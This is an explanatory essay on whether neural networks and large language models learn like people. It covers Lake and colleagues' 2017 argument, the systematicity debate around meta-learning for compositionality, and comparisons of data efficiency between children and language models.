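# Do large language models learn like people? The arguments of computational cognitive scientists

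## What the 2017 paper meant by learning and thinking like a person

Computational cognitive science uses formal models to study how people learn and reason. A researcher states a hypothesis about the mind precisely enough to run it as a program, gives the program the same task as adults or children, and compares the answers. The mathematics comes mostly from probability theory. In a profile at CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, Joshua Tenenbaum, a professor of the subject, describes two aims: to understand human learning in computational terms and to build systems that come closer to human learners' capacities.

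In 2017 Tenenbaum applied this approach to the neural networks that then led AI, together with Brenden Lake (then at New York University), Tomer Ullman (then at MIT and Harvard) and Samuel Gershman (Harvard). In *Building machines that learn and think like people*, they argued that networks had matched human scores on several tasks without learning those tasks as people do, and they set out what they thought was missing. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries from other researchers and a reply. Lake now runs a laboratory at Princeton and writes in *Brenden M. Lake* that it still concentrates on "human cognitive abilities that elude the best AI systems".

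A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. Gradient-based learning trains the network by making many small changes to these weights to reduce its error. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text and usually gets further training to follow instructions and solve problems. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a broad body of data before any training on particular tasks. A trained LLM can also learn a new task from examples or instructions in its input, without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Scaling means improving models by increasing their size, training data and computation while keeping the same general method.

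Lake and colleagues first published the paper online in November 2016, before LLMs existed in anything like their present form. Their examples are networks that classified images or played video games, so later researchers have had to work out what the argument implies for LLMs.

### Pattern recognition and model building

The article mainly contrasts two kinds of learning, pattern recognition and model building. In pattern recognition, the learner looks for features that predict an outcome, such as the label of an image or a high score in a game. In model building, the learner constructs a causal account of whatever produces the data, and can then use it to explain what happened, imagine what would have happened otherwise, and plan what to do next.

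A network can learn from many pictures which towers of wooden blocks will fall. A person with some grasp of weight and support can make the same judgment, and can also say what would happen if someone glued two blocks together, bumped the table or replaced the wood with lead. The person can answer these questions by changing the inputs to a mental model they already have, whereas a network that only recognizes patterns may need new features or new training for each one.

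Researchers at Facebook had built a network for such towers, called PhysNet. It matched people on photographs of real towers and beat them on synthetic images. But it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 scenes to learn one judgment, whether a stack of two to four cubes would fall. Lake and colleagues thought PhysNet fell short of people because it needed so much training for that one judgment and could do little else with what it learned.

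In one of the commentaries, Leyla Roskan Çağlar and Stephen José Hanson called this contrast a meaningless dichotomy. They argued that neural networks do build models, though implicit ones, and that the article was wrong to demand explicit representations of objects and relations. Lake and colleagues replied that genuine model building could run on many architectures, including some without conventional symbols. To them, the important point was that people build models quickly and then reconfigure them for new tasks without retraining. This version of the claim is better because a researcher can test it without first settling what counts as a model inside a network.

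### The ingredients

Lake and colleagues called two of the ingredients, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, "start-up software", meaning abilities present early in infancy. They took no position on whether infants are born with these abilities or learn them quickly. Ullman, in *Building Models of Commonsense Reasoning*, illustrates both with a coffee mug that someone hurls across a room. We use intuitive physics to picture where the mug will land and how it will shatter, and intuitive psychology when we wonder why the person threw it.

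At two months, and possibly earlier, infants expect objects to persist, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through one another. One hypothesis is that people reason about how objects behave with something like the physics engine in a video game. The mind would build a rough model of the scene, with approximate masses and forces, and simulate it a short time ahead.

Lake and colleagues illustrate intuitive psychology with an agent A who moves toward a box and an agent B who blocks the way. B seems to be hindering A. But if the box holds something harmful and A does not know it, B is protecting A. If A does know and wants the thing anyway, B is being paternalistic. A theory based on visual cues needs another exception for each variation, while an observer who attributes goals and beliefs to A and B can reach all three interpretations from the same few assumptions. Formal models of this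 ability are built on the assumption that agents choose efficient means to their ends, and are used to infer the goals and beliefs that would make the agents' actions sensible.

The remaining ingredients concern how people learn and how they use what they have learned.

A *causal model* resembles, at some level of abstraction, the process that produced the data. A causal model of a handwritten letter, for example, represents the pen strokes that formed it. A model can generate similar data without being causal. Some neural networks of the time could produce convincing handwritten digits by steps that had little in common with writing.

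*Compositionality* means building and understanding new things from known parts and the rules for combining them. Someone who sees an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle can think of it as two wheels joined by a platform, with a post on the platform and handlebars on the post. They have little left to learn because they already know the parts from scooters and motorcycles.

*Learning-to-learn* is the way that earlier tasks make later ones easier. A fast learner needs it. One example of a new letter, for instance, doesn't show how much that letter varies from writer to writer. People still generalize sensibly from one example, so they must be using knowledge of how much letters vary in general, which they can have learned from other letters. Such prior knowledge is one form of inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer some generalizations over others that fit the same data.

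The last ingredient addresses a drawback of the others. Rich models are slow to use, but people understand a new scene in a fraction of a second. Lake and colleagues suggested that the mind combines deliberate *planning* with *fast inference*, in which it learns to recognize patterns in its own earlier reasoning and skips to the likely answer. Their engineering example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in which a network proposes promising moves and a search procedure looks ahead from them. Pattern recognition is useful here as an aid to a model of the game.

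### The Characters Challenge

To make the argument concrete, the article proposed two challenges for machines, one of which was learning new handwritten characters. On the standard benchmark for digits, which has 6,000 training images of each digit, the best networks had an error rate of 0.2%, very close to human performance. A person, however, can learn a new letter from one example, and can then draw new versions of it, break it down into strokes, and invent more letters that would fit the same alphabet.

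The recognition part of the test required picking out a new instance of a character after seeing it once. Lake and colleagues reported that people made 4% errors, while convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, made 23% after pretraining on five alphabets. With pretraining on thirty alphabets, the networks' error rate fell to two or three times the human rate, so the gap depended on the amount of pretraining. Lake and colleagues considered five alphabets a roughly fair comparison, since they estimated that a person has learned the equivalent of a few hundred such characters at most.

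Bayesian program learning (BPL), a rival model that Lake and Tenenbaum had published with another colleague in 2015, used three of the researchers' ingredients. BPL treats each character as a small program for drawing it. The program picks simple pen movements from a library, joins them into strokes, and places the strokes in relation to each other. Given one image, BPL searches for programs likely to have produced it. It scores each candidate by multiplying the probability of the program, given earlier characters, by the probability of the image if that program had drawn it. After training on the same five alphabets, which contain about 150 characters, BPL reached human level both at recognizing new characters and at drawing new examples of them.

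BPL's success shows that causal, compositional knowledge of strokes is enough to learn letters quickly. It is weaker evidence that people learn letters this way. It also doesn't show where a learner would get such knowledge, because the researchers had built some of the important structure into BPL. They acknowledged this and said that people might learn that structure, and that a human-like machine should learn it too.

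### The Frostbite Challenge

The other challenge was Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game. The player jumps between moving ice floes, and each jump onto an active floe adds a piece to an igloo. The player must avoid birds, bears and the water, and reach the finished igloo before time runs out.

DeepMind had trained a network called the deep Q-network, or DQN, on 49 Atari games, and it had equaled or beaten a professional gamer on 29 of them. The network estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward a player can expect from taking action *a* in situation *s* and playing as well as possible from then on. It then picks the action with the highest value. It learns these values from the pixels on the screen and the score, and in the original study it started afresh for each game. It had particular trouble with Frostbite. The table shows Lake and colleagues' comparison, with scores as a share of the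 professional's.

| Player | Experience of Frostbite | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Professional gamer | about 2 hours | 100% |
| Original DQN | 924 hours | under 10% |
| Later DQN variant | 5 hours | under 2% |
| Same variant | 100 hours | 8% |
| Same variant | 200 hours | about 44% |
| Same variant | full training | 172% |
| Random play | none | about 1.5% |

After five hours the later variant was hardly better than chance, but it ended well above the professional. The learning curve shows how much more experience it needed than a person. Someone who looks only at the final score will miss this and conclude that the machine had overtaken people.

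Ullman and Tenenbaum also tried the game themselves. Each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then practiced. Within 15 to 20 minutes, they had scored 7,810 and 6,710 points in single games, while the professional averaged 4,335 over thirty games. The trial was informal, both players had every reason to try hard, and single games are not directly comparable to an average. Even with a generous allowance for this, the gap between their 20 minutes of practice and hundreds of hours is very large. People do bring years of other experience to a new game. The authors accepted this objection and saw it as another way of making their own point.

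The challenge also includes eleven new goals for a player who already knows Frostbite. Among them are getting the lowest possible score, getting as close as possible to 300 points without going over, touching every ice floe on the screen exactly once, and beating a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them.

In all of these, the rules of the game stay the same and only the definition of success changes. A player who has a model of what each action leads to can use it to make a new plan. The DQN has no such model. Its values describe how good each action is for the ordinary score, and they are wrong for any other goal. Even choosing the lowest-valued action every time would not reliably produce the lowest score, because each value is calculated on the assumption that the player will go for points on every later move. To narrowly beat a friend, the player must also judge how the friend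 is doing and what would embarrass them.

Lake and colleagues conjectured that a competent human player could switch between such goals with little or no further learning. The conjecture is plausible, but they did not report an experiment on it, so the evidence for it is weaker than the numbers on learning speed.

### How rich are people's models?

Several commentators thought the article gave people too much credit. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford pointed to the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they understand how a fridge stays cold or how a crossbow works but, when pressed, can offer only contradictory fragments of an explanation. They compared human knowledge to case law, in which a judge settles each new case by finding ingenious links to earlier ones and nobody writes down a complete theory.

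Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus agreed with the general thrust of the article but objected to its idea of a model. If you carry some small creatures in a closed steel box, you know they will still be inside when you arrive, even if you have no idea where in the box they started or how they move. A physics simulation needs that information. Davis and Marcus also argued that a physics engine is too good at physics to be a theory of human thought. It handles a balance beam or a gyroscope without difficulty, whereas people make systematic mistakes about balance beams and mostly find gyroscopes baffling.

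In their reply, Lake and colleagues said that they had never meant theories of the kind physicists write. A game engine is a crude simplification, and how detailed the mental version is, if one exists, is a question for experiments. They also argued that shallow knowledge can still be causal. People match a new case to old ones by causal structure rather than surface features, they said, just as a judge looking for a precedent compares the nature of the offense and ignores the plaintiff's surname.

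The reply handles the fridge example well. It handles the steel box less well, because even a coarse simulation has to place the creatures somewhere before it can start. The reply doesn't address the gyroscope. It also lowers the standard for machines, including LLMs. If people's models are patchy and sometimes inconsistent, then similar flaws in a machine's knowledge don't prove that it thinks differently from people. A better test would be whether the machine applies its knowledge to new cases based on their causes or their surface features.

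Other commentators named ingredients missing from the list, chiefly emotion, a body that acts on the world, and learning from other people within a culture. Some added learning from language. Lake and colleagues agreed that all of these matter but thought their own ingredients were a more practical place to start.

### Three questions to keep apart

The phrase "learn and think like people" covers several claims, and evidence for one of them is often not evidence for the others.

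Kriegeskorte and Mok (2017), in *Building machines that adapt and compute like brains*, a commentary on the article, described what would show that a machine learns by the same process as people. They argued that a good model should not only perform as well as people but also predict their errors and reaction times on particular items. A network that gets as many answers right as people do, but makes its mistakes on different items, would fail this test. Since humans are biological organisms, the model should also use the same representations and algorithms as the brain.

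One standard is whether the machine ends up with the same abilities as a person. How it learned them does not matter, so a machine that needs a thousand times more data can still qualify. But its abilities must also be broad. The best Frostbite network achieved a superhuman score on the one goal it was trained for, but Lake and colleagues expected it to fail at the other eleven goals without retraining.

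The 2017 article does not say that general AI, meaning a machine about as versatile as a person, must learn like people, though it is often read that way. It says it has "little pertinence" to AI research that does not try to imitate people, and it calls such research perfectly reasonable. A footnote quotes a standard textbook on the Wright brothers, who succeeded at flight after they stopped imitating birds. The article does say that studying people would help engineers, at least for the things that people do well. The reply adds that building general AI and building machines that learn like people may not always be the same goal, and that the best design for one might not be the best for the other.

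## Whether neural networks combine known parts as people do

People have used compositionality as an argument against neural networks for longer than any other ingredient in the 2017 article. The argument also involves systematicity and productivity, which are easy to confuse with compositionality.

The sentence "John loves the girl" is compositional because its meaning comes from its words and their arrangement, and because "loves" contributes the same thing here as in other sentences. A person's understanding of it is systematic if they also understand "the girl loves John", which rearranges the same parts. It is productive if they can also handle longer and more complex sentences, such as "John loves the girl who owns the cat that chased the rat", including sentences that nobody has ever uttered. A learner can be systematic without being productive if, for example, it handles every rearrangement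 of a four-word sentence but fails at ten words.

### The 1988 argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Fodor and the cognitive scientist Pylyshyn used systematicity to argue against connectionism, the view that neural networks of simple units explain how people think.

1. Human thought is systematic. Nobody can think that John loves the girl and yet be unable to think that the girl loves John. Someone who memorizes a phrase book, by contrast, can learn any page without the others.
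2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain why there are no minds with such gaps.
3. A symbolic system explains it. Its representation of "John loves the girl" contains separate symbols for John, for loving and for the girl. A system that can build this representation already has everything it needs for "the girl loves John".
4. A network does not explain it. A connection between two units means only that activity in one affects activity in the other, and training sets the connections according to the statistics of experience. A network can therefore have a unit for one of the two thoughts and none for the other.
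5. So connectionism fails as a theory of thinking, although networks may still be the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could behave systematically. Someone could build only networks that have both units, or could make a network run a symbolic program. But they argued that being a network doesn't guarantee systematicity, and they asked for a mechanism that would enforce it. One systematic network therefore doesn't refute them. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that a training method that reliably produced systematic networks would be a much more serious challenge.

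They also argued from productivity, but their opponents could reject that argument by denying that human abilities are unlimited, since people do badly with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The argument from systematicity is harder to reject because it doesn't assume unlimited ability.

Symbolic systems can also fail to be systematic, because a programmer can add a rule that, for instance, allows "John" as the subject of "loves" but never as its object. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) accept this in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, but argue that symbolic systems, unlike neural networks, are systematic by default, because such a gap requires an extra rule.

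### Meta-learning for compositionality

In 2018 Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni published a test called SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions such as WALK WALK. The networks they tested mostly failed on longer commands containing a verb, such as "jump", that had appeared in training only on its own.

Five years later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reported that they had "successfully" addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), trains a network on many tiny languages to give it practice at learning new ones.

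Each training episode starts with a random grammar that stays hidden from the network. Four invented words stand for colors, and three others act on their neighbors, for example by repeating or reordering the colors. A program uses the grammar to generate 14 study examples, each a phrase with its row of colored circles, and some new phrases as queries. The network receives a query and all 14 examples as one input and has to produce the query's colors. Gradient-based learning then adjusts the weights. The same words mean something else in the next episode, so memorizing their meanings doesn't help. The network can only improve by getting better at working out meanings from examples and combining them.

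Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, on 100,000 episodes. The network had only 1.4 million adjustable parameters. They froze these parameters during testing, so the network could learn about a new grammar only in context.

The test grammar did not occur in training. In it, dax is RED, wif is GREEN and lug is BLUE. Three further words are functions:

| Function | Effect | Example |
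|---|---|---|
| fep | repeats the color before it three times | dax fep = RED RED RED |
| blicket | puts the color after it between two copies of the color before it | wif blicket dax = GREEN RED GREEN |
| kiki | swaps everything before it with everything after it | dax kiki lug = BLUE RED |

The study examples show that kiki applies last in "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The words to its left, "wif blicket dax", give GREEN RED GREEN, and the word to its right, "lug", gives BLUE. Kiki swaps the two sides, so the answer is BLUE GREEN RED GREEN.

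Lake and Baroni taught this grammar to 25 adults, who spent about 23 minutes on it and could look at the examples throughout. The adults gave the algebraic answer, the one that follows from the rules, in 80.7% of cases, and MLC did so in 82.4%. On queries whose outputs were longer than those in any study example, the adults got 72.5% right and MLC 77.8%.

The close match in accuracy is weak evidence, because Lake and Baroni had trained for it. They replaced the right answer with a human-like mistake in 20% of the training queries, a share chosen to fit the adults' accuracy. Some of these mistakes turned every word into a single color, as if fep and kiki were color words too. Others mixed up the two sides of a function. Even so, one-color-per-word translations made up 56.3% of the network's errors, compared with 24.4% of people's.

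More impressively, the same network got every query right when it always gave its most probable answer. This was the best of ten training runs, but Lake and Baroni report in their supplement that the average run reached 92.9%. A transformer trained in the ordinary way, on the 14 study examples alone, got nothing right in any of ten runs.

Lake and Baroni also compared how well different models predicted people's answers. For each model, they added up the logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to those answers. A total closer to zero means a better prediction. The main alternative was a symbolic model that uses the correct grammar and makes human-like mistakes. They also scored most of the models on a second, open-ended task, in which 29 other people guessed the colors for phrases such as "fep wif" without seeing any examples.

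| Model | Learning from examples | Open-ended guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic, random lapses only | −538.8 | not tested |
| Symbolic, human-like mistakes | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
| MLC | −358.1 | −693.1 |
| MLC trained for both tasks | −349.2 | −635.7 |

When there are examples to learn from, plain MLC and the better symbolic model perform equally well. On the open-ended task, MLC does much better. Most people in that task followed three habits: one color per word, colors in the order of the words, and a different meaning for each phrase. The symbolic model has only these habits. MLC had trained on other participants' guesses, so it could also learn the irregular patterns in people's behavior. The result shows that a network can learn these patterns from human data, but not that it would develop them without such data.

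MLC also did well on some tests in standard benchmarks. In three SCAN tests of new word combinations, its error rate was 0.22% or less, while the ordinary transformer failed on 99% of the "jump" items. On COGS, a benchmark in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas, MLC's error rate was 0.87% on tests of words in new roles. But its error rate was 100% on SCAN's length test, which requires longer outputs than any in training, and on three types of new sentence structure in COGS. MLC had learned to use known words in new combinations (systematicity) but not to produce longer outputs or new sentence structures (productivity). Its 77.8% accuracy on longer outputs in the color task is consistent with this, since those outputs were longer than the study examples but no longer than outputs in the training episodes.

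Lake and Baroni acknowledged this limit, concluding that MLC succeeds when a new episode resembles the training episodes and that meta-learning alone will not enable a standard network to generalize beyond them. They also said that children do not learn from thousands of grammar exercises, so MLC models the adult skill and not how people acquire it.

### The critics

Woydt and colleagues examined the 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check the MLC network during training. In 179 of them, the same set of three functions had already occurred in training under other names, so a high score could come from fitting new words into familiar patterns. On its worst episode, the network got only 41% right. It treated a word for "twice" as if it meant "thrice", although the study examples rule this out.

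In the 2023 supplement, Lake and Baroni report testing MLC on 26 rules that had never occurred in training, and it applied them correctly more than 99% of the time. However, these rules were new arrangements of two colors, and MLC had been trained on many other rules of the same general form.

Goodale and Mascarenhas call MLC a kind of pretraining, because the network trains on one enormous task and its weights do not change afterward. This is partly a disagreement about terminology, and the same description would fit in-context learning in LLMs. But the training does affect the comparison with people, who managed the task without practicing on 100,000 grammars of the same family.

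They tested the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic on 100 random queries in the test grammar, trying every assignment of words to colors. It got 51 of the queries right under every assignment and 25 wrong under every assignment. One query it failed was very similar to one it could answer. Suppose zup is a fourth color word, which the study examples show only on its own. The network could answer "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", but it was right only 46% of the time on "wif blicket zup kiki zup fep". This is rather like understanding "John loves John" but often misunderstanding "the girl loves John".

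Lake suggested in an email that they shuffle the study examples, in case their order was lowering accuracy. Accuracy rose to 64%, but the order would not affect a learner that had grasped the rules. The color should not matter either, yet in the original order accuracy was 62% when zup was green and 16% when it was yellow.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also varied the rule for "thrice". The network could learn to repeat a color two to eight times, the range used in training, but not once or nine times. New networks trained without fourfold repetition could not reliably learn "four times", even though their training included three and five. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would learn it without trouble, but they did not test any people.

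Lake and Baroni's stated limit covers some of these failures, such as repeating a color nine times, but not the main result of Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. They retrained the network with the original method, and it scored 95.2% on the standard test. They then gave it study examples of a rule *f*, which reverses the order of its inputs, and a rule *g*, which keeps it. Each query chained three steps, either *f*-*g*-*f* or *g*-*f*-*g*.

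To test the parts separately, they asked the network for the inner two steps alone, and for the outer step alone with the correct inner result filled in. The network got both parts right in 98.8% of cases for *f*-*g*-*f* and 100% for *g*-*f*-*g*, but it scored 0% and 2.6% on the whole chains.

The network answered *f*-*f*-*f* perfectly but mostly gave the same answer to *f*-*g*-*f*, so length was not the obstacle. The human-like mistakes in training did not cause the failure either, since one of Lake and Baroni's own networks, trained without them, failed in the same way.

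A defender of MLC could say that such chains were rare in training, where about three-quarters of the queries used at most one function. That defense implies that a new episode "resembles" the training episodes only if the network has practiced almost exactly that combination, which is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint. Compositional-ARC, a visual version of MLC that uses puzzles on colored grids, has a similar weakness. Willkomm and colleagues cite its result that accuracy on three-step combinations fell from 87% to 21% when the training left out two-step combinations.

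Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet tested people on the chain queries. Their result shows that MLC does not reliably apply the rules it has seen, but MLC may still behave like people, who strayed from the rules in about a fifth of their answers to easier queries. I expect most adults could manage an *f*-*g*-*f* chain if they were allowed to work it out in steps, but that is a guess.

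Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that even a perfect imitation of people would not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge, which was to explain why there are no minds with gaps. They describe that challenge correctly. Lake and Baroni do propose practice as the missing mechanism, an idea Lake has since developed with Kazuki Irie under the name "incentives and practice". So far, however, practice has produced networks with many gaps.

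### Large language models

The chain result may not apply to LLMs, because they can write out intermediate steps, while Willkomm and colleagues' network had to produce its colors in one go. If the network had written down the inner result and then applied the outer step, it would have solved nearly every chain, because it answered the questions for those two steps correctly. Woydt and colleagues think that learners need something like this, a way to check and correct the rules they have inferred before they answer.

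Lake and Baroni tested GPT-4 on the color task in 2023. It got 58% right when they gave it the examples from shortest to longest and all ten queries together. It got 39% with one query at a time and 14% with everything in random order. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models have changed so much since.

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) studied a related ability, forming a rule by combining logical parts. In an earlier experiment, people saw small sets of shapes and guessed which ones were "wudsy", getting the correct labels after each set. The hidden rule could be "blue or small", or one that depended on the other shapes in the set, such as "same color as another object". Loo and colleagues tested LLMs on the same 112 rules, with the task put into words. The table shows accuracy on the last quarter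 of the objects, after there had been time to learn.

| | Rules about single objects | Rules that refer to other objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B, a small open model | 96.9% | 78.4% |

These models were not the newest even in 2025, and they were already about as accurate as people, but their rules could still be different. When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rule, the stated rule agreed with GPT-4's own labels about 96% of the time. But its final statement was equivalent to the true rule in only 44% of cases when the rule was about single objects, and never when the rule referred to other objects. Instead of "same color as another object", it listed large circles, medium triangles and small circles that were not green. GPT-4 was combining parts, but it combined features of the examples it had seen and missed the relation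 between the objects. People may do some of this too, since the earlier experiment had not recovered usable rules from them.

Loo and colleagues then trained Gemma further on people's answers. On new lists of objects, it accounted for 84.8% of the variation in how often people called each object "wudsy", more than a Bayesian model did. The Bayesian model builds its rules from logical symbols, much as the model of handwriting in the 2017 article builds letters from strokes. Gemma still matched people's answers well on 20 rules that the researchers had left out of the extra training, most likely because those rules shared components with the others. It did not match them well on rules about which color is in the majority or minority, an idea that appeared in none of the 112 rules. MLC likewise handles new combinations of practiced parts far better than new parts.

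Two later comparisons find larger differences between LLMs and people. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) used the number game, in which a player sees a few numbers that fit a hidden concept and judges which others fit. People switched between exact rules and rough similarity, and could generalize from a single example. LLMs relied more on mathematical rules and needed more examples.

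*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) is closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's concern with sentence structure. The LLMs it tested did consistently worse on passive sentences than on active ones. They extended a grammatical pattern only when they could rely on similarity of meaning, while people could also get from one grammatical form to another without it. This suggests that LLMs can combine words well in general but still depend on meaning where people can rely on form alone.

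## How much data people and language models need

The LLMs that did about as well as people in those tests had been trained on thousands of times more text than the people had ever heard or read. Data efficiency is how much a learner achieves from a given amount of experience. It can refer to the experience a learner needs to acquire a language and general knowledge of the world, or to the further experience it needs to master a single new task, such as a card game. LLMs compare very badly with people on the first measure but much better on the second.

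### Words heard and tokens read

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the developmental psychologist Michael Frank (2023) estimated that children who hear a lot of speech get up to about a million words a month, and children who hear little get about 100,000. LLM training data is counted in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The table uses Frank's figures, and its last column compares each learner with a five-year-old who hears a lot of speech.

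| Learner | Words or tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 0.1 |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 1 |
| Keen reader aged 20 | 400 million | about 7 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 500 billion | about 8,000 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 1 trillion | about 17,000 |
| Industry model, from a leak | 3.6 trillion | 60,000 |

Frank puts the data gap between people and language models at a factor of 10³ to 10⁵, depending on which people and models one compares. Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, so outsiders can't calculate an exact ratio for the newest models. In Oppenheimer's *Baby Geniuses* (2026), the psychologist Chen Yu puts the gap at 10⁴ to 10⁵ for today's LLMs.

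The figures for children look sound. For *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) recorded family homes for most of the day over nearly three years. The speech around one child came to roughly 10 million words a year, close to Frank's upper estimate.

The ratio overstates how inefficient LLMs are, because their training text also teaches them law, chemistry and programming, which no five-year-old knows. A fairer comparison gives a model as many words as a child hears and tests what it learns. In an interview reported in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), Frank said that toddlers produce sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, but that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, becomes "a nonsense generator" if it trains on 30 million. In his 2023 paper, he wrote that models trained on human amounts of text show no in-context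 learning, while a child who has heard much less can pick up the rules of a new board game at school.

Results from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, are more favorable to language models. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Wilcox (2025), one of the organizers, argues that the cost of large-scale training shuts out many researchers and makes the rest avoid risks. On the competition's own tests, the winning design in the first round outscored models trained on trillions of words. Many of those tests measure whether a model can tell which of two sentences is grammatical. So a network can learn a good deal of English grammar from about as much language as a person gets, but it doesn't learn to hold a conversation or take on a new task.

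Part of the remaining gap may come from the tests. As Frank points out, researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give LLMs complex reasoning problems. But adults also pass most of the LLMs' tests, after encountering a small fraction of the language LLMs are trained on, so easier tests for children can't explain the whole gap.

### Evolution as pretraining

Children don't start from nothing, and in 2017 this was already a common objection to comparing people with networks. Someone learning Frostbite has played other games, and the human brain is the product of millions of years of evolution, which one could regard as a huge pretraining phase. A network with the same background might generalize just as well.

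Lake and colleagues agreed that people have a much richer starting point, which their list of ingredients was meant to describe. But they doubted that a conventional network would acquire it just by training on many related tasks. They thought earlier experience helps most when the learner has represented it in terms of parts and causes.

They also doubted that unlimited data would be enough. Evolution can alter the design of a brain through slow trial and error, while gradient-based learning adjusts the weights within a design that a researcher has already chosen. They thought this kind of learning might never reach some of the necessary structures, however much data it had. They considered it worth exploring whether enough data would work, but weren't sure that was a realistic hope.

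One weakness of comparing evolution to pretraining is that pretraining gives an LLM a vocabulary and a large store of facts, and evolution can't have given children either. None of our distant ancestors heard modern English, and the human genome, with about three billion base pairs, can hold less than a gigabyte of information. It can pass on a way of learning and perhaps some basic expectations about objects and people. If that explains why children need less data, they have a better inductive bias, and researchers can try to give a network one too.

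### Giving networks a better bias

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths started with a Bayesian model that favors certain kinds of linguistic pattern. They used it to generate many small artificial languages and trained a neural network to learn each one from limited data. As in MLC, this gave the network practice at learning. The practice transferred the Bayesian model's preferences into the network's initial weights, a step they call distilling. The network could then learn new formal patterns from few examples, as the Bayesian model can. It could also learn parts of English syntax from ordinary sentences, a task such Bayesian models can't handle in practice.

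A cruder method is pre-pretraining, which briefly trains the model on artificial sequences before any real text. Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, based their sequences on Noam Chomsky's theory that children are born with constraints on what a grammar can look like. These wordless sequences consist of nested phrases, agreement between subjects and verbs, and markers for places that a phrase has moved from, as "what" has in "What did she buy?"

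A model with a billion parameters was trained on web text for 25,000 steps. Another had 500 steps of pre-pretraining first, each of which replaced about 15.3 later steps, so it needed about 17,350 steps on web text to predict equally well. Including pre-pretraining, it took about 17,850 steps, 29% fewer than the first model.

On a test of English grammar, however, the second model scored 75.5% and the first 75.8%. Sequences of matching brackets, in which pairs may cross each other, saved just as many steps, so whatever helped the model was probably not specific to human grammar. The model trained on linguistic sequences was more humanlike in one respect, since it learned text in reversed order less readily than the bracket-trained model did.

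In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) first trained models on piano music, protein sequences, invented grammars or cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to a local rule. They then trained the models on English, Dutch and Chinese text from BabyLM. After the best of this preparatory training, a model needed about 60% of the usual number of tokens to reach the same prediction error. Again, scores on language tests did not reliably improve. Training first on English Wikipedia worked far better than any of these alternatives.

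Reducing the data a model needs to 60% or 70% of the usual amount is useful to engineers, especially for languages with little written text. But this saves less than a factor of two, and the gap between language models and people is a factor of thousands. Children may still have strong biases, though the ones researchers have put into networks by pre-pretraining are either the wrong ones or too weak to explain much of the gap.

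### Learning from a child's recordings

Children also see, touch and do things while they hear words, and the people talking to them respond to what they do. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues, including Lake, tested how much sight alone could help. They used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings cover about 1% of the child's waking hours and yielded 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

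The researchers trained two linked networks, one for images and one for words. Each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes an utterance's numbers more similar to those for the frame that went with it and less similar to those for other frames. If "ball" often occurs when a ball is in view, its numbers end up close to those for pictures of balls. The networks had no built-in assumptions about what words can mean.

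The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures to choose from, so guessing would score 25%. On frames from the same child's life, it averaged 61.6% across 22 concepts. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, got 66.7%. When the researchers shuffled the training data so that utterances no longer matched their frames, accuracy fell to 26.7%, so the model was learning from words and sights occurring together.

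The model did much worse on photographs of new objects against a white background, scoring 34.7% across 64 concepts, while CLIP scored 99.4%. Recognizing a crib in the child's own home doesn't show that the model can recognize cribs in general. The model also had help that children don't have, because it received utterances already transcribed and split into words.

Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the exercise with two more children. The approach worked again, though accuracy varied between the children's recordings. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, used a larger dataset of 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. Their best model scored 81.6% on new photographs of 60 common objects, but its vision network had already learned from about 1.7 billion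 internet images. At every amount of data tested, accuracy was far lower, though still above chance, when the vision network had trained only on the children's video.

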